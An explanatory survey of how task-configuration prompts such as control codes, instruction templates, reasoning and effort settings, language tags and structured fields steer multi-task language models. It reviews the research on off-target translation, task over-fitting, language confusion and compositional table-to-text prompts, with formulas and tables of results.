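# Task-configuration prompts in multi-task language models: how far they control behaviour, and where control fails

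## One model, many tasks, and the signal that selects one

Task-configuration prompts are the parts of a language model's input that select which task the model performs and what form its output takes. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the preceding text, and it writes by picking one token after another. Researchers used to build separate models for translation, summarising and answering questions, which needed no signal to select a task because each performed only one. A multi-task model can translate a paragraph or summarise it, so the input must contain something besides the paragraph to select the task.

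A control signal is any part of the input meant to select what the model does rather than supply material to work on. It can be a word at the front of the text, a labelled field, a sentence of plain English or a switch in an app's menu. A task configuration is a set of control signals that together specify the type of task, the kinds of input and the kinds of output. Each component, such as the output type, is called a field.

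In symbols, a multi-task model computes

p_θ(y | c, x),

the probability of an output y given a control signal c and material x. If someone asks for a German version of "That is good.", x is the English sentence, c is the request for German, and y is a candidate output such as "Das ist gut." The θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. The notation extends that of Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, whose model continued text under a code and so needed no separate symbol for the material. Since a model writes token by token, the probability of a whole output is a product,

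p_θ(y | c, x) = p_θ(y₁ | c, x) · p_θ(y₂ | y₁, c, x) · … · p_θ(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, c, x),

and c bears on every factor. So do the tokens already written. Once an output has begun as a two-word answer, the later factors depend on that beginning as well as on the request.

The formula uses the same θ for every value of c, so training that improves summaries changes the same parameters that produce translations. The formula also separates c from x, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. If the model treats the words "long answer" as a command in one place and as ordinary text in another, it has learned that difference from its training data.

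Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then further adjusts the numbers in θ using a smaller set of examples, chosen for the tasks the developers care about.

### The forms a signal takes

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) treated translation, classification, summarising and question answering as text in, text out, with a short prefix to specify the task. Their model, T5, received inputs such as "translate English to German: That is good." Some prefixes were little more than the name of a dataset. The tag "mnli", for instance, went before a pair of sentences when the model had to output whether the first implied the second. Raffel and colleagues found that the exact wording of a prefix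 had limited impact, and they did not pursue the matter. This fits the idea that fine-tuning had made the prefix into a label whose English meaning mattered little.

CTRL, from the same year, was trained from the start on sequences that each began with a control code for the text's domain, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. When the text opened with "A knife", the Horror code produced a passage with a scream and a spider, while the Reviews code produced a satisfied customer's note on a kitchen tool. A second code could narrow the first, so adding "Rating: 5.0" after Reviews produced praise and adding "Rating: 1.0" produced complaints.

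Two years later the field turned to written instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a model of 137 billion parameters, which they named FLAN, on more than 60 datasets with ten hand-written templates for each. They also trained versions without instructions for comparison, so one translation request appears in their work in three forms:

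- the bare sentence, "The dog runs."
- the same sentence after a tag with the task and dataset, "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]"
- "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'"

The version trained with instructions did substantially better than the other two on types of task absent from fine-tuning. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, took the same approach with a smaller model, T0, and collected templates from 36 contributors. One template reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and software replaces the fields in braces with text from the dataset.

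Structured fields are between a tag and a sentence. *Improving Cross-task Generalization of Unified Table-to-text Models with Compositional Task Configurations* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) places several of them before each table and question, for example `[Task: QA] [Input: query] [Input: table] [Output: short answer]`. Each field takes one of a few values, so a user can compose a configuration for a task that no training dataset contained, which isn't possible when the prompt is just a dataset name.

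Users of current chat models mostly write instructions, and developers add switches. These switches are often in the chat template, the fixed layout that software puts around a conversation to mark who wrote each message. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), users of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can end a message with "/no_think" to get an answer without long written reasoning first. The template can do the same by placing an empty block of reasoning at the start of the reply. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows the prompt for a poem about the ocean with reasoning on and off, and the empty block is the only difference. For its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) puts a line such as "Reasoning: high" in the system message, which precedes the conversation.

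With hosted models, the developer sets a value in the request. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and OpenAI offers six for GPT-5.6, from none to max. These graded levels have partly replaced the on/off switch for thinking. Users of the Claude app cannot turn thinking off on the newest models, and Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* advises them to choose a lower effort level if they want less of it.

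### Four tests of control

"Control" covers several properties, and a signal can have one without another. For example, a user gives a model a table of music awards and asks how many times a certain song won Album of the Year. With the output type set to "short answer", the model writes "Two times". The user then changes the output type to "long answer" and expects a full sentence with the same information.

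The weakest requirement for the field is that it has an *effect*, meaning that p_θ(y | c, x) and p_θ(y | c′, x) differ when x is held fixed and c is replaced with another value c′. CTRL's knife example meets this requirement. Our table model would too, even if it wrote a sentence for only one in five long-answer requests and "Two times" for the rest.

*Sufficiency* is much more demanding, because it requires nearly all of the probability to fall on outputs that meet the request, for every table and question in the intended range. Developers of current models are fairly open that some of their settings fall short of this. The closest current equivalent of "long answer" is probably the verbosity setting of the GPT-5 models, which OpenAI says influences the level of detail but sets no hard limits. OpenAI likewise warns in its gpt-oss guide that specifying a format in the prompt does not guarantee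 output in that format. A developer who needs the guarantee has to enforce the format during generation by ruling out tokens that would break it. Thinking switches can fall short too. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports inferential text in answers to multiple-choice and open-ended questions even with the thinking setting off or at its minimum.

A model can also produce the requested behaviour every time the signal is present without the signal having any effect. For example, a model that always gives long answers, whatever the field contains, satisfies every request for a long answer.

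Now suppose the table model writes a full sentence each time, but gets the number of awards wrong more often than it did when it answered in two words. The field has then failed on *selectivity*, which requires every attribute the user did not ask to change to keep the same distribution under c and c′. A change in such an attribute is a side effect, so what counts as one depends on what the user took the setting to mean. Anthropic states that effort applies to all the tokens a model produces, including its calls to outside tools, and that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. Someone who understood "effort" as thinking time would call the skipped check a side effect, but Anthropic documents it as part of the trade-off. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of replies, though the same person might expect lower effort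 to shorten them.

The remaining test is *composition*, whether settings that appeared only separately in training work when combined. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the code for a politics forum and an opening in French, a pairing they had not found in the training data, and the model continued in French about American immigration policy. This single sample shows that the combination can work, but not how often it does.

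Researchers usually study this with zero-shot tests, which use a task or combination for which the model had no training examples. Some use the term more loosely than others. Wei and colleagues removed every dataset of a task type from fine-tuning before they tested on that type. Chen and colleagues counted a new dataset as zero-shot even though the model had already been trained on that kind of question answering. A good zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence of composition unless the reader knows what the researchers held out.

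The long answer about a table is also a real case, from Chen and colleagues. In their training data, the "long answer" field accompanied summaries of tables but never questions. When they asked for long answers to questions, a version of the model trained without the task-type field still gave short ones, even with the output field set to "long answer". They therefore described configurations as entangled with the model's parameters. Checking the field only on summaries would not have revealed this failure, because the field had accompanied long outputs throughout training.

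Standard scores can hide whether a model got the form or the content of an answer wrong. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to a reference answer. BLEU, originally designed for translation, measures how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in a reference text, and it penalises outputs that are too short. If the reference is "Two times", exact match gives zero both to "Three times", which has the requested form but the wrong content, and to a correct full sentence, which has the right content but not the requested form. To measure control, researchers need to score form and content separately, or at least read the outputs, as Chen and colleagues did here.

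### Two senses of "interpretable"

Researchers often want control to be interpretable as well as reliable, but they use "interpretable" in two senses. In the predictive sense, a reader who sees a configuration can tell in advance what the model will do. Keskar and colleagues had this sense in mind when they wrote that control codes allow "predictable variation" in the text. In the mechanistic sense, each field of a configuration corresponds to an identifiable function inside the model. Chen and colleagues were closer to this sense when they proposed "pluggable" configurations. Each would govern a more atomic function, and users could add or remove it separately.

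Reliable control and an understanding of the mechanism can exist separately. A thinking switch could behave the same way in a million conversations without anyone knowing how the network implements it. A researcher could also find the exact part of a network that responds to "long answer", but other fields might still override that instruction so often that including it predicts little about the answer's length.

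Prediction is also tied to a particular θ, so what a user learned about a setting on one model may not hold on another. Anthropic warns that the same effort level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and advises developers to test again before they carry a setting over.

Writing a prompt in plain English doesn't by itself provide either kind of interpretability. A person can easily read an instruction, but the model may not use the words as the person would. Sanh and colleagues took no position on why prompts help, and noted that other researchers had challenged the idea that prompts succeed because of their meaning.

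Evidence for the mechanistic sense has to come from inside the network. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, which is one way a field at the top of a prompt can affect a word far below it. Researchers can compare activations under two settings, or overwrite some of them and see whether the behaviour changes.

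Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, did this for a simpler signal, the marker in a chat template that shows who wrote a message. They placed identical text in the model's own turn and in the user's turn, and in 13 of 25 open models the activations distinguished the model's own message. They then edited six of the models, one of them both with and without thinking, by replacing the message's values along eight directions at each layer with those from the user version. When asked who wrote the message, the edited models answered "you" at a rate of at most 0.07, but they still answered at least 93 per cent of unrelated arithmetic questions correctly. This is roughly what we would expect to see if a field had its own internal function. However, authorship is much narrower than a task or an output type, and the method found no such distinction in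 the other 12 models.

Developers can also try to build the separation into the model. A LoRA adapter leaves the model's own weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices), that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adapter is easy to attach and detach, like the pluggable part that Chen and colleagues wanted. But its output still passes through the layers that every other task uses, so the selectivity test is needed to check whether it changes only one function.

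## How training gives a control signal its meaning

When developers add a control tag such as "<2es>" to a model's vocabulary, the model starts with arbitrary numbers for it, and only the training examples connect it to Spanish. A phrase such as "translate to Spanish" already has associations from pre-training, but fine-tuning can strengthen or override them. In both cases, the signal's effect depends on the training examples it appeared in and on whether anything else in those examples carried the same information.

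Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss,

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | c, x)],

where E stands for the average over training examples, each with a signal c, material x and a reference output y. The loss is high when the model gives the reference a low probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The formula contains no separate reward for using c. A model gains from reading the signal only if that improves its predictions.

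### When a signal is redundant

The lowest loss any model can reach is H(Y | C, X), the conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows both the signal and the material. A model that ignores the signal can get down to H(Y | X). The difference between them,

H(Y | X) − H(Y | C, X) = I(Y; C | X),

is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the signal adds for someone who already has the material. Now suppose that anyone could infer the signal from the material in every training example, so that c = f(x) for some function f. The signal then adds nothing, the difference is zero, and a model that ignores c can reach the same loss as one that reads it.

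The same assumption means that the material x never occurs in training with any other signal c′. The pair (c′, x) has zero weight in the average, so the loss doesn't depend on p_θ(y | c′, x). The training data therefore don't determine what the model outputs when the signal doesn't match the material.

Suppose developers train a translation model on German→English, French→English and English→French examples, with a tag for the target language in front of each input. The model can fit these data equally well by following the tag or by ignoring it and translating English into French and any other language into English.

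| Input | Tag | Output if the model follows the tag | Output if it ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | to English | English | English |
| French | to English | English | English |
| English | to French | French | French |
| German (never in training with this tag) | to French | French | English |

Given "Das ist gut." and the tag "to French", one rule produces "C'est bien." and the other produces "That is good." Other rules also fit the training examples, such as copying the input whenever the pairing is unfamiliar. More examples of the same three kinds would not help choose between them. The "long answer" field in the 2022 table-to-text experiments had a similar problem because it accompanied only summaries in training.

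With English→German examples added, English inputs come with two different tags, so a model has to use the tag to determine which language to write. But German inputs still always lead to English, so a model could fit all the training data while ignoring the tag on those inputs.

Which rule a network learns depends on things outside the loss, such as its architecture and starting values. Models that score equally well on the training directions may therefore behave very differently on a new direction, and some may handle it correctly.

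### Translations into the wrong language

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) put a token for the target language at the start of each input and left the rest of the network unchanged. Google supported over 100 languages, so a separate model for every pair would have meant about 10,000 models.

One of their models was trained only on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish, so the source language already determined the target and the tag was redundant. On Portuguese→Spanish, which it had not seen in training, it scored 21.62 BLEU, against 30.91 for translating through English in two steps and 31.50 for a model trained directly on the pair. A tag that was redundant in training can therefore still select the target language, but the result was weaker for less related languages. A larger model scored 9.14 on Spanish→Japanese, about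 half the 18.00 for translating through English.

The same design worked less well in *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). A model trained on German→English and English→French scored 6.0 BLEU on German→French, while translating through English scored 31.7. Several differences might explain why Google got better results, though neither experiment isolates the cause. Google had far more data and used a different type of network, and Portuguese is much closer to Spanish than German is to French.

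Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, trained several versions of one network on the same German, Spanish and French data, always paired with English. They varied details such as the batch size and the method for setting the starting values. Nearly all versions matched the baselines on the training directions, but their scores differed widely on the unseen directions, where one version failed completely. We would expect this if the training data did not determine how to translate in directions it did not include.

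They also measured the failure as it developed during training. Let i be the language of the input and z the language of the output, which they identified with separate software. If the tag controls the output language, i is almost no help in predicting z, and the mutual information I(i; z) is close to zero. If every Spanish input comes out in English, i determines z. In a version with large batches, I(i; z) rose during training while translation quality on the unseen pairs fell. Quality on the training directions kept improving, so a developer who chose the final model by its score on those directions could easily choose one that translated the unseen pairs badly. When the model was asked to translate one Russian sentence into Chinese, the output was Chinese early in training, then included some English words, and was eventually all English.

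Researchers call this an off-target translation, and the off-target rate is the share of outputs in the wrong language. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model on ten languages, each paired with English, and tested it on the 90 directions that did not involve English. The off-target rate averaged 29 per cent and reached 95 per cent for Turkish→Gujarati. Of the outputs in the wrong language, 77 per cent were in English, which is what a model would produce for any non-English input if the tag had no effect. Another 15 per cent were copies of the input.

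The copies may have a simpler cause. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LCS*, used OPUS-100, a 100-language collection in which some "translations" are in the wrong language. With the tag in front of the input, their model answered in the input language 38.71 per cent of the time on unseen language pairs. After they removed the faulty training examples, this fell to 2.51 per cent, and the share of answers in the requested language rose from 44.38 to 81.64 per cent. Some of the faulty examples had presumably trained the model to leave tagged text unchanged.

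Redundancy alone doesn't explain another result from Chen, Ma and colleagues. When they gave each language its own output tokens, shared with no other language, the off-target rate dropped from 29 to 5 per cent. When they separated the input tokens as well, the rate rose to 84 per cent, although the language pairs in training were the same. They think that without any shared vocabulary the model learned a false link between input and output languages and ignored the tag. Plausibly, the model learned to use the tag on English inputs, which came with ten different tags, and does the same for other languages only if it processes them similarly to English.

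### Breaking the correlation

If redundancy is the cause, adding examples in which the tag carries information that the input lacks should help. Gu and colleagues tried two ways to do this. Translation networks usually have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In the first method, they trained the decoder alone before translation training, with the encoder's contribution set to zero, so only the tag and the words already written could indicate the output language. The second method was back-translation, in which a model generates artificial sentence pairs for the missing directions, so that every input language appears with every tag.

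On a set of United Nations documents, the average score for unseen directions was 15.0 BLEU without either method, 30.6 with decoder training and 37.1 with the better form of back-translation. A model trained on real examples for all directions scored 36.8. Gu and colleagues put the gain from back-translation at roughly 4 to 22 BLEU, depending on the languages. But the number of pairs that need artificial data grows with the square of the number of languages. Back-translation also adds the missing combinations to the training data, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence that the tag would work on a combination absent from training.

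In a 2021 experiment, Wang and colleagues took the failed model, trained on German→English and English→French, and added a denoising task. They masked 30 per cent of the tokens in English sentences, put the tag "to English" in front, and trained the model to restore the original. English inputs now appeared with both tags, so the model could no longer infer the tag from the input. The score on German→French rose from 6.0 to 31.1 BLEU, almost level with translating through English, even though German had still never appeared with the tag "to French".

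The loss did not require this result, since the model could have read the tag for English inputs and ignored it for German ones, but it evidently learned something more general. Training without denoising on all four directions between English and the other two languages also makes the tag informative for English inputs, and it gave 27.3 BLEU. On the harder United Nations data, Wang and colleagues report that denoising raised the share of outputs in the right language from 57.49 to 95.76 per cent. The principle of pairing the same material with different signals also matters in training thinking switches.

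### Competition from the words already written

Even when a tag is informative, the model can also infer the language from the output so far, because each new token depends on the ones before it. During training those earlier tokens come from the reference, so they are always in the requested language. After a word or two of French, the tag is redundant for the rest of the sentence. Suppose English inputs are paired with French and German outputs equally often. Ignoring the tag then need add only about 0.69 nats to the loss per sentence, however long the sentence is, because the model has to guess between the two languages only once.

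When a model generates text by itself, its earlier words can be in the wrong language. Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*. They gave a model Dutch sentences with tags for other languages and supplied the beginning of the output. The decoder's activations for different languages formed separate clusters when that beginning was in the requested language, even for language pairs unseen in training, but merged when it was in English. The clusters stayed separate for English inputs with a Dutch beginning, where the model had plenty of practice with the tags.

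The clusters come from a two-dimensional plot of 200 sentences, so by themselves they are modest evidence that the tag loses its influence. Sun and colleagues found a matching pattern in finished translations when they checked the language of each stretch of five words. With the tag at the start of the decoder, the share of stretches in the requested language fell by about 20 percentage points over the course of a translation, and the share in English rose by about as much. A tag in the encoder had a steadier effect but came with the copying problem described above. They show both failures with a German question about getting through airport security that was meant to be translated into French. The model repeated the German question when the tag was in the encoder and produced an English one when it was in the decoder.

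Zan and colleagues then used unlikelihood tuning to try to make the model follow the tag. They took ordinary training pairs, replaced the tag with one for a wrong language, and trained the model to lower the probability of the sentence under that tag. The loss for each token in these examples is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the loss grows as p rises. After 500 updates, the average off-target rate over 12 unseen directions fell from 62.2 to 2.2 per cent, and the rate for Chinese→French fell from 99.5 to 1.0 per cent. This fits their explanation, but the mismatched examples also weaken the link between the input language and the output language, so we can't infer from the method's success how much each cause contributed.

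### Audio models and task over-fitting

The task often can't be determined from a speech recording alone. OpenAI trained its Whisper model both to transcribe and to translate speech, and a German recording could call for either, so the model needs the task signal to determine which to do. But Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *SALMONN* that a model can learn to use its training signals properly and still fail on new ones.

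Their model connects Whisper's encoder, and a second encoder for other sounds, to Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters. They trained only a LoRA adapter and a small connecting module on twelve kinds of task, each with a written instruction. They used the same 960 hours of read speech for transcription, identifying speech sounds and answering questions, so a model that ignored the instructions would have had a higher training loss.

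The model did well on these tasks, but it could barely follow instructions that audio training hadn't covered. It followed the instruction for 29 per cent of general-knowledge questions asked aloud, and for 4 per cent of questions that required it to combine speech with background sounds. When the researchers asked for a story based on a recording, it never wrote one. Sometimes it responded as if it had received a familiar instruction, such as one to transcribe. Tang and colleagues call this task over-fitting, and they explain it with Bayes' rule. With c as the instruction and x as the recording,

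p(y | c, x) = p(y | x) · p(c | y, x) / p(c | x).

The denominator is the same for every candidate output, so their ranking depends on how probable each output is for this recording before any instruction, p(y | x), and how well the instruction fits it, p(c | y, x). Training on large numbers of short transcripts and captions makes p(y | x) high for outputs of that kind and so low for a story that the instruction can't make up the difference. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the probabilities. Even with an instruction to write a story, the model assigned a higher probability to a caption than to a story.

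They also restored the missing abilities without further training, by lowering the scaling factor that multiplies the adapter's contribution to the network. When they reduced it from 4.0, the value used in training, to about 2.0 at test time, the model began to tell stories and answer the harder questions, but it became considerably worse at the tasks it had been trained on. Vicuna had evidently kept the ability to follow such instructions, and the adapter had been overriding it.

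To avoid the loss in performance, Tang and colleagues used the model with the lower setting to write twelve stories about audio clips, then trained the normal model on them, one story per step. The trained model followed every request for a story, 98 per cent of the spoken general-knowledge questions and 73 per cent of the questions about combined speech and sounds. Its error rate for transcribing clear speech stayed at 2.1 per cent, but a score for describing sounds fell from 47.6 to 40.3. Extra training on long transcripts or on stories without audio did not have the same benefit, so the training had to include examples of a different kind of response to a recording, though twelve were enough.

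### Language confusion in current models

General-purpose language models now do much of this without special tags. A user writes "Answer in Korean", or writes in Korean and expects a reply in Korean. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) defines language confusion as answering in a language other than the one the user explicitly or implicitly requested, or switching language partway through. *OLA* (2026) treats off-target translation as the same phenomenon in machine translation.

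Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, found that leading commercial models rarely produced responses with even one character from an unwanted script, at least on translation. Newer versions have since replaced several of the models they tested.

| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters (% of responses) | Stray Latin characters (% of responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
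| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27 | 5.07 |

These are mostly slips within an answer, and misreading the request is probably not their main cause. At points where Qwen3-8B might switch language, a token in the right language was among its three most likely choices 99.29 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues trace some of the slips to the final layer, where tokens from languages with a lot of training data tend to have larger vectors and so get higher scores. They note that this can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since tokens in both languages have large vectors.

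Smaller open models do worse, particularly when the prompt is in one language and the requested answer in another. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on requests for answers in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. When the prompt was in the same language as the requested answer, 83.48 per cent of responses contained no words from any other language. When the prompt was in English, the figure was only 43.88 per cent. It rises to 93.66 per cent if English words are acceptable, and some of them surely are, since technical terms and abbreviations are often English. But the gap between the two kinds of prompt suggests that the language of the prompt still affects the language of the answer, even when the prompt requests a different one.

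Models can also answer in the wrong language when that language isn't English. When *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions in Hausa, the model answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language from a different region. The languages that cause trouble also vary by model. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared six small models and found that patterns of confusion were most alike within the same model family. A user who knows which languages one model confuses therefore can't assume that another model confuses the same ones.

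The pairing of languages in the training data still matters. *CC-Tuning* (2025) found frequent language confusion in models trained with SDRRL, a method for transferring knowledge from well-resourced languages. SDRRL's training examples often have an input in one language and an output in another. Choo and colleagues reduced confusion with a method similar to unlikelihood tuning. They found the first token in a wrong language, compared the most likely alternatives at that position, and trained the model to prefer those in the right language. With English words allowed, the share of clean responses rose from 96.68 to 99.19 per cent over five tests, and average accuracy on other tasks barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved almost the same share but lowered accuracy from 58.35 to 50.71 per cent.

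An explicit request can make a large difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts an answer to a mathematics problem as a success only if the number is right and the text is in the problem's original language. When the researchers switched the prompt to English for a GLM model, about 15 per cent of answers met both conditions. Adding an instruction that named the desired language raised this to about 72 per cent. They also found that changing only the answer cue, the short text that introduces the answer, lowered the share of responses in the right language by 4 to 49 percentage points but hardly changed the share of correct numbers.

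## Compositional task configurations for table-to-text models

Chen and colleagues encountered the same problem outside translation, in models that answer questions about tables, describe tables in a sentence, or check claims against them. They wrote each prompt as a set of separate fields, then removed one kind of field at a time to measure how much each kind contributed.

Work on compositional task configurations started from *UnifiedSKG* (2022), which converted 21 tasks on tables, databases and other structured data into a text-to-text format and fine-tuned T5 on them. One copy of the smaller T5 trained on all 21 tasks averaged 60.08, slightly below the 60.82 averaged by 21 separate copies. The paper attributes this to the inputs being too varied for the model to learn shared parameters effectively. A version that left T5 fixed and trained a short prefix of vectors for each task averaged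 61.84.

Chen and colleagues thought part of the problem was the usual signal, a dataset name, which doesn't show a model what two tasks have in common and doesn't help it with a new task. They illustrate this with a model trained to give short answers about tables and to summarise tables in a sentence. When a user asks which awards a musical act received in 2010 and 2016, the model answers "Best Vocals", because it has learned to give only short answers to questions.

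### Four kinds of field

Chen and colleagues replaced the name with four kinds of field, always in the same order: task type, dataset name, input types and output types. For the question about Album of the Year awards, which is in the style of a dataset called WikiSQL, the prompt begins:

`[Task: QA] [Dataset: WikiSQL] [Input: query] [Input: table] [Output: cells] [Output: short answer]`

The question and the table follow, each between start and end markers. Software writes the table as text, first the headers and then each row, with vertical bars between cells. The model lists the relevant cells, here the two winning entries, and then writes "Two times" in a part marked as the answer. The fields make up less than 5 per cent of the whole sequence.

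They trained on five datasets and kept five others for testing. Two of the training sets also appeared in a second version.

| Dataset | Use | Task type | Material | Requested output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | training | QA | question, table | cells, short answer |
| WikiSQL, second version | training | QA | question, table | short answer |
| WikiTQ | training | QA | question, table | short answer |
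| SQuAD | training | QA | question, passage | short answer |
| ToTTo | training | Summarization | table | cells, long answer |
| ToTTo, reversed | training | Cell-generation | sentence, table | cells |
| TabFact | training | Fact-checking | claim, table | binary answer |
| NQ-Tables | test | QA | question, table | short answer |
| HybridQA | test | QA | question, table, passage | short answer |
| TAT-QA | test | QA | question, table, passage | short answer |
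| FEVEROUS | test | Fact-checking | claim, table, passage | binary answer |
| FeTaQA | test | Summarization | question, table | cells, long answer |

The test prompts left out the dataset name, since the model had never seen the new names. The ten datasets are a narrow test of composition because they include only two new pairings. HybridQA, TAT-QA and FEVEROUS combine a table with a passage, which the model had seen only separately. FeTaQA combines a question with a long answer. NQ-Tables has the same configuration as WikiTQ and tests only whether the model can handle new data.

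FeTaQA is the case that led to the claim about entanglement. Nan, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *FeTaQA*, collected questions that need a full sentence in reply. One asks how destructive a German submarine was, and the answer gives the number of ships it sank, their total tonnage and the size of another ship that it damaged. No training dataset asked for this, but two of them covered parts of it. From WikiSQL the model had learned to find the cells that a question is about. From ToTTo it had learned to turn a given set of cells into a sentence. (The researchers supplied the cells as the start of the output in ToTTo and did not train the model to produce them.) So they composed this configuration:

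`[Task: Summarization] [Input: query] [Input: table] [Output: cells] [Output: long answer]`

The task type here is "Summarization", although FeTaQA is a question-answering dataset and Chen and colleagues list it as one in their overview. They recast the task as summarising a table with a question in mind, a choice that mattered a good deal, as the ablations below show.

### Results against the dataset-name baseline

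For comparison, Chen and colleagues retrained the UnifiedSKG system on the same five datasets, with only dataset names to indicate the task. They used two sizes of T5, base (220 million parameters) and large (770 million). The scores below are for datasets that neither system was trained on.

| Dataset and measure | Base, names | Base, fields | Gain | Large, names | Large, fields | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
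| NQ-Tables (exact match) | 37.8 | 39.4 | 1.6 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 0.4 |
| FeTaQA (BLEU) | 0.6 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 0.7 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| HybridQA (exact match) | 22.5 | 28.9 | 6.4 | 34.1 | 38.0 | 3.9 |
| TAT-QA (exact match) | 18.2 | 20.8 | 2.6 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 0.4 |
| FEVEROUS (accuracy) | 67.5 | 68.9 | 1.4 | 41.4 | 75.0 | 33.6 |
| Average | 29.3 | 35.8 | 6.5 | 27.8 | 40.4 | 12.6 |

The measures for NQ-Tables and FeTaQA differ from the labels in Chen and colleagues' own results table, which has BLEU for NQ-Tables and exact match for FeTaQA. The labels look swapped. Their few-shot charts have them the other way round, and their score of 29.9 for a T5-base model trained directly on FeTaQA matches the 29.91 BLEU that *UnifiedSKG* reports. (Their introduction calls the FeTaQA scores F1, which is a third measure.)

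T5-large's headline average gain of 12.6 points comes almost entirely from two of the five datasets. The model gained 33.6 points on FEVEROUS and 24.5 on FeTaQA, which together make up 58.1 of the 62.8 points gained across all five. Its gains on the other three average about 1.6 points.

The FEVEROUS gain probably comes more from a weak baseline than from the fields. With dataset names, T5-large scored 41.4, far below T5-base's 67.5. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that 56 per cent of the dataset's claims are supported by the evidence and 39 per cent are refuted. If the test set has a similar mix, always answering "supported" would have easily beaten the T5-large baseline. If the FEVEROUS score had risen by only 1.4 points, as it did for T5-base, the average gain for T5-large would have been 6.1 points instead of 12.6, about the same as for T5-base.

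The FeTaQA gain is real, but it is mainly a gain in form. BLEU's penalty for short outputs is a multiplier,

penalty = exp(1 − r/c),

where r is the total length of the references and c is that of the outputs. Nan and colleagues give an average of 18.9 words for FeTaQA answers, against 1.7 for WikiTQ. A model that replies in three words therefore gets a penalty of about exp(1 − 6.3) = 0.005, and can't score above 0.5 out of 100 even if every word is right. The baseline's 0.6 and 0.7 are what we would expect from short answers, whether correct or not.

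We also cannot tell from a score of 25.2 how many of the longer answers were correct. In *UnifiedSKG*, people judged 100 FeTaQA outputs from each of three model sizes, all trained on the dataset. BLEU rose only from 29.00 to 31.73 between the smallest and the largest model, while the share of correct answers rose from 36.0 to 57.3 per cent.

FeTaQA may also not have been entirely new to the model. Nan and colleagues built the dataset from ToTTo. Annotators saw a ToTTo sentence, wrote a question that it would answer, and could edit the sentence to fit. Chen and colleagues' model was trained on ToTTo, so it had been trained to write this kind of sentence, and its training data may have included some of the test answers. The baseline was trained on ToTTo too, so the overlap can't explain the difference between the two systems. But we should expect lower scores on long answers from a different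 source.

The fields made little difference on the five training datasets, where the name already identifies the task. They raised the average from 64.2 to 64.8 for T5-base and from 68.5 to 69.0 for T5-large. When the researchers trained the models further on 8 to 128 examples from a test dataset, the fields helped most with the fewest examples. The advantage shrank on HybridQA, TAT-QA and FEVEROUS as the number grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new examples gradually overrode what the model had learned about the fields.

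### Which field controls the form of the answer?

The comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of the fields, because Chen and colleagues also added the markers around each part and had the model list cells before some answers. In their more informative ablations, they retrained T5-base several times, leaving one kind of field out of the prompts each time, and tested each version on the new datasets.

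| Fields in training and test | FeTaQA | NQ-Tables | HybridQA | TAT-QA | FEVEROUS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 20.8 | 68.9 | 35.8 |
| No dataset name | 21.2 | 36.1 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 68.1 | 34.1 |
| No task type | 0.4 | 38.4 | 28.3 | 21.3 | 68.5 | 31.4 |
| No input types | 20.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 68.3 | 35.3 |
| No output types | 17.3 | 34.8 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 68.2 | 30.9 |

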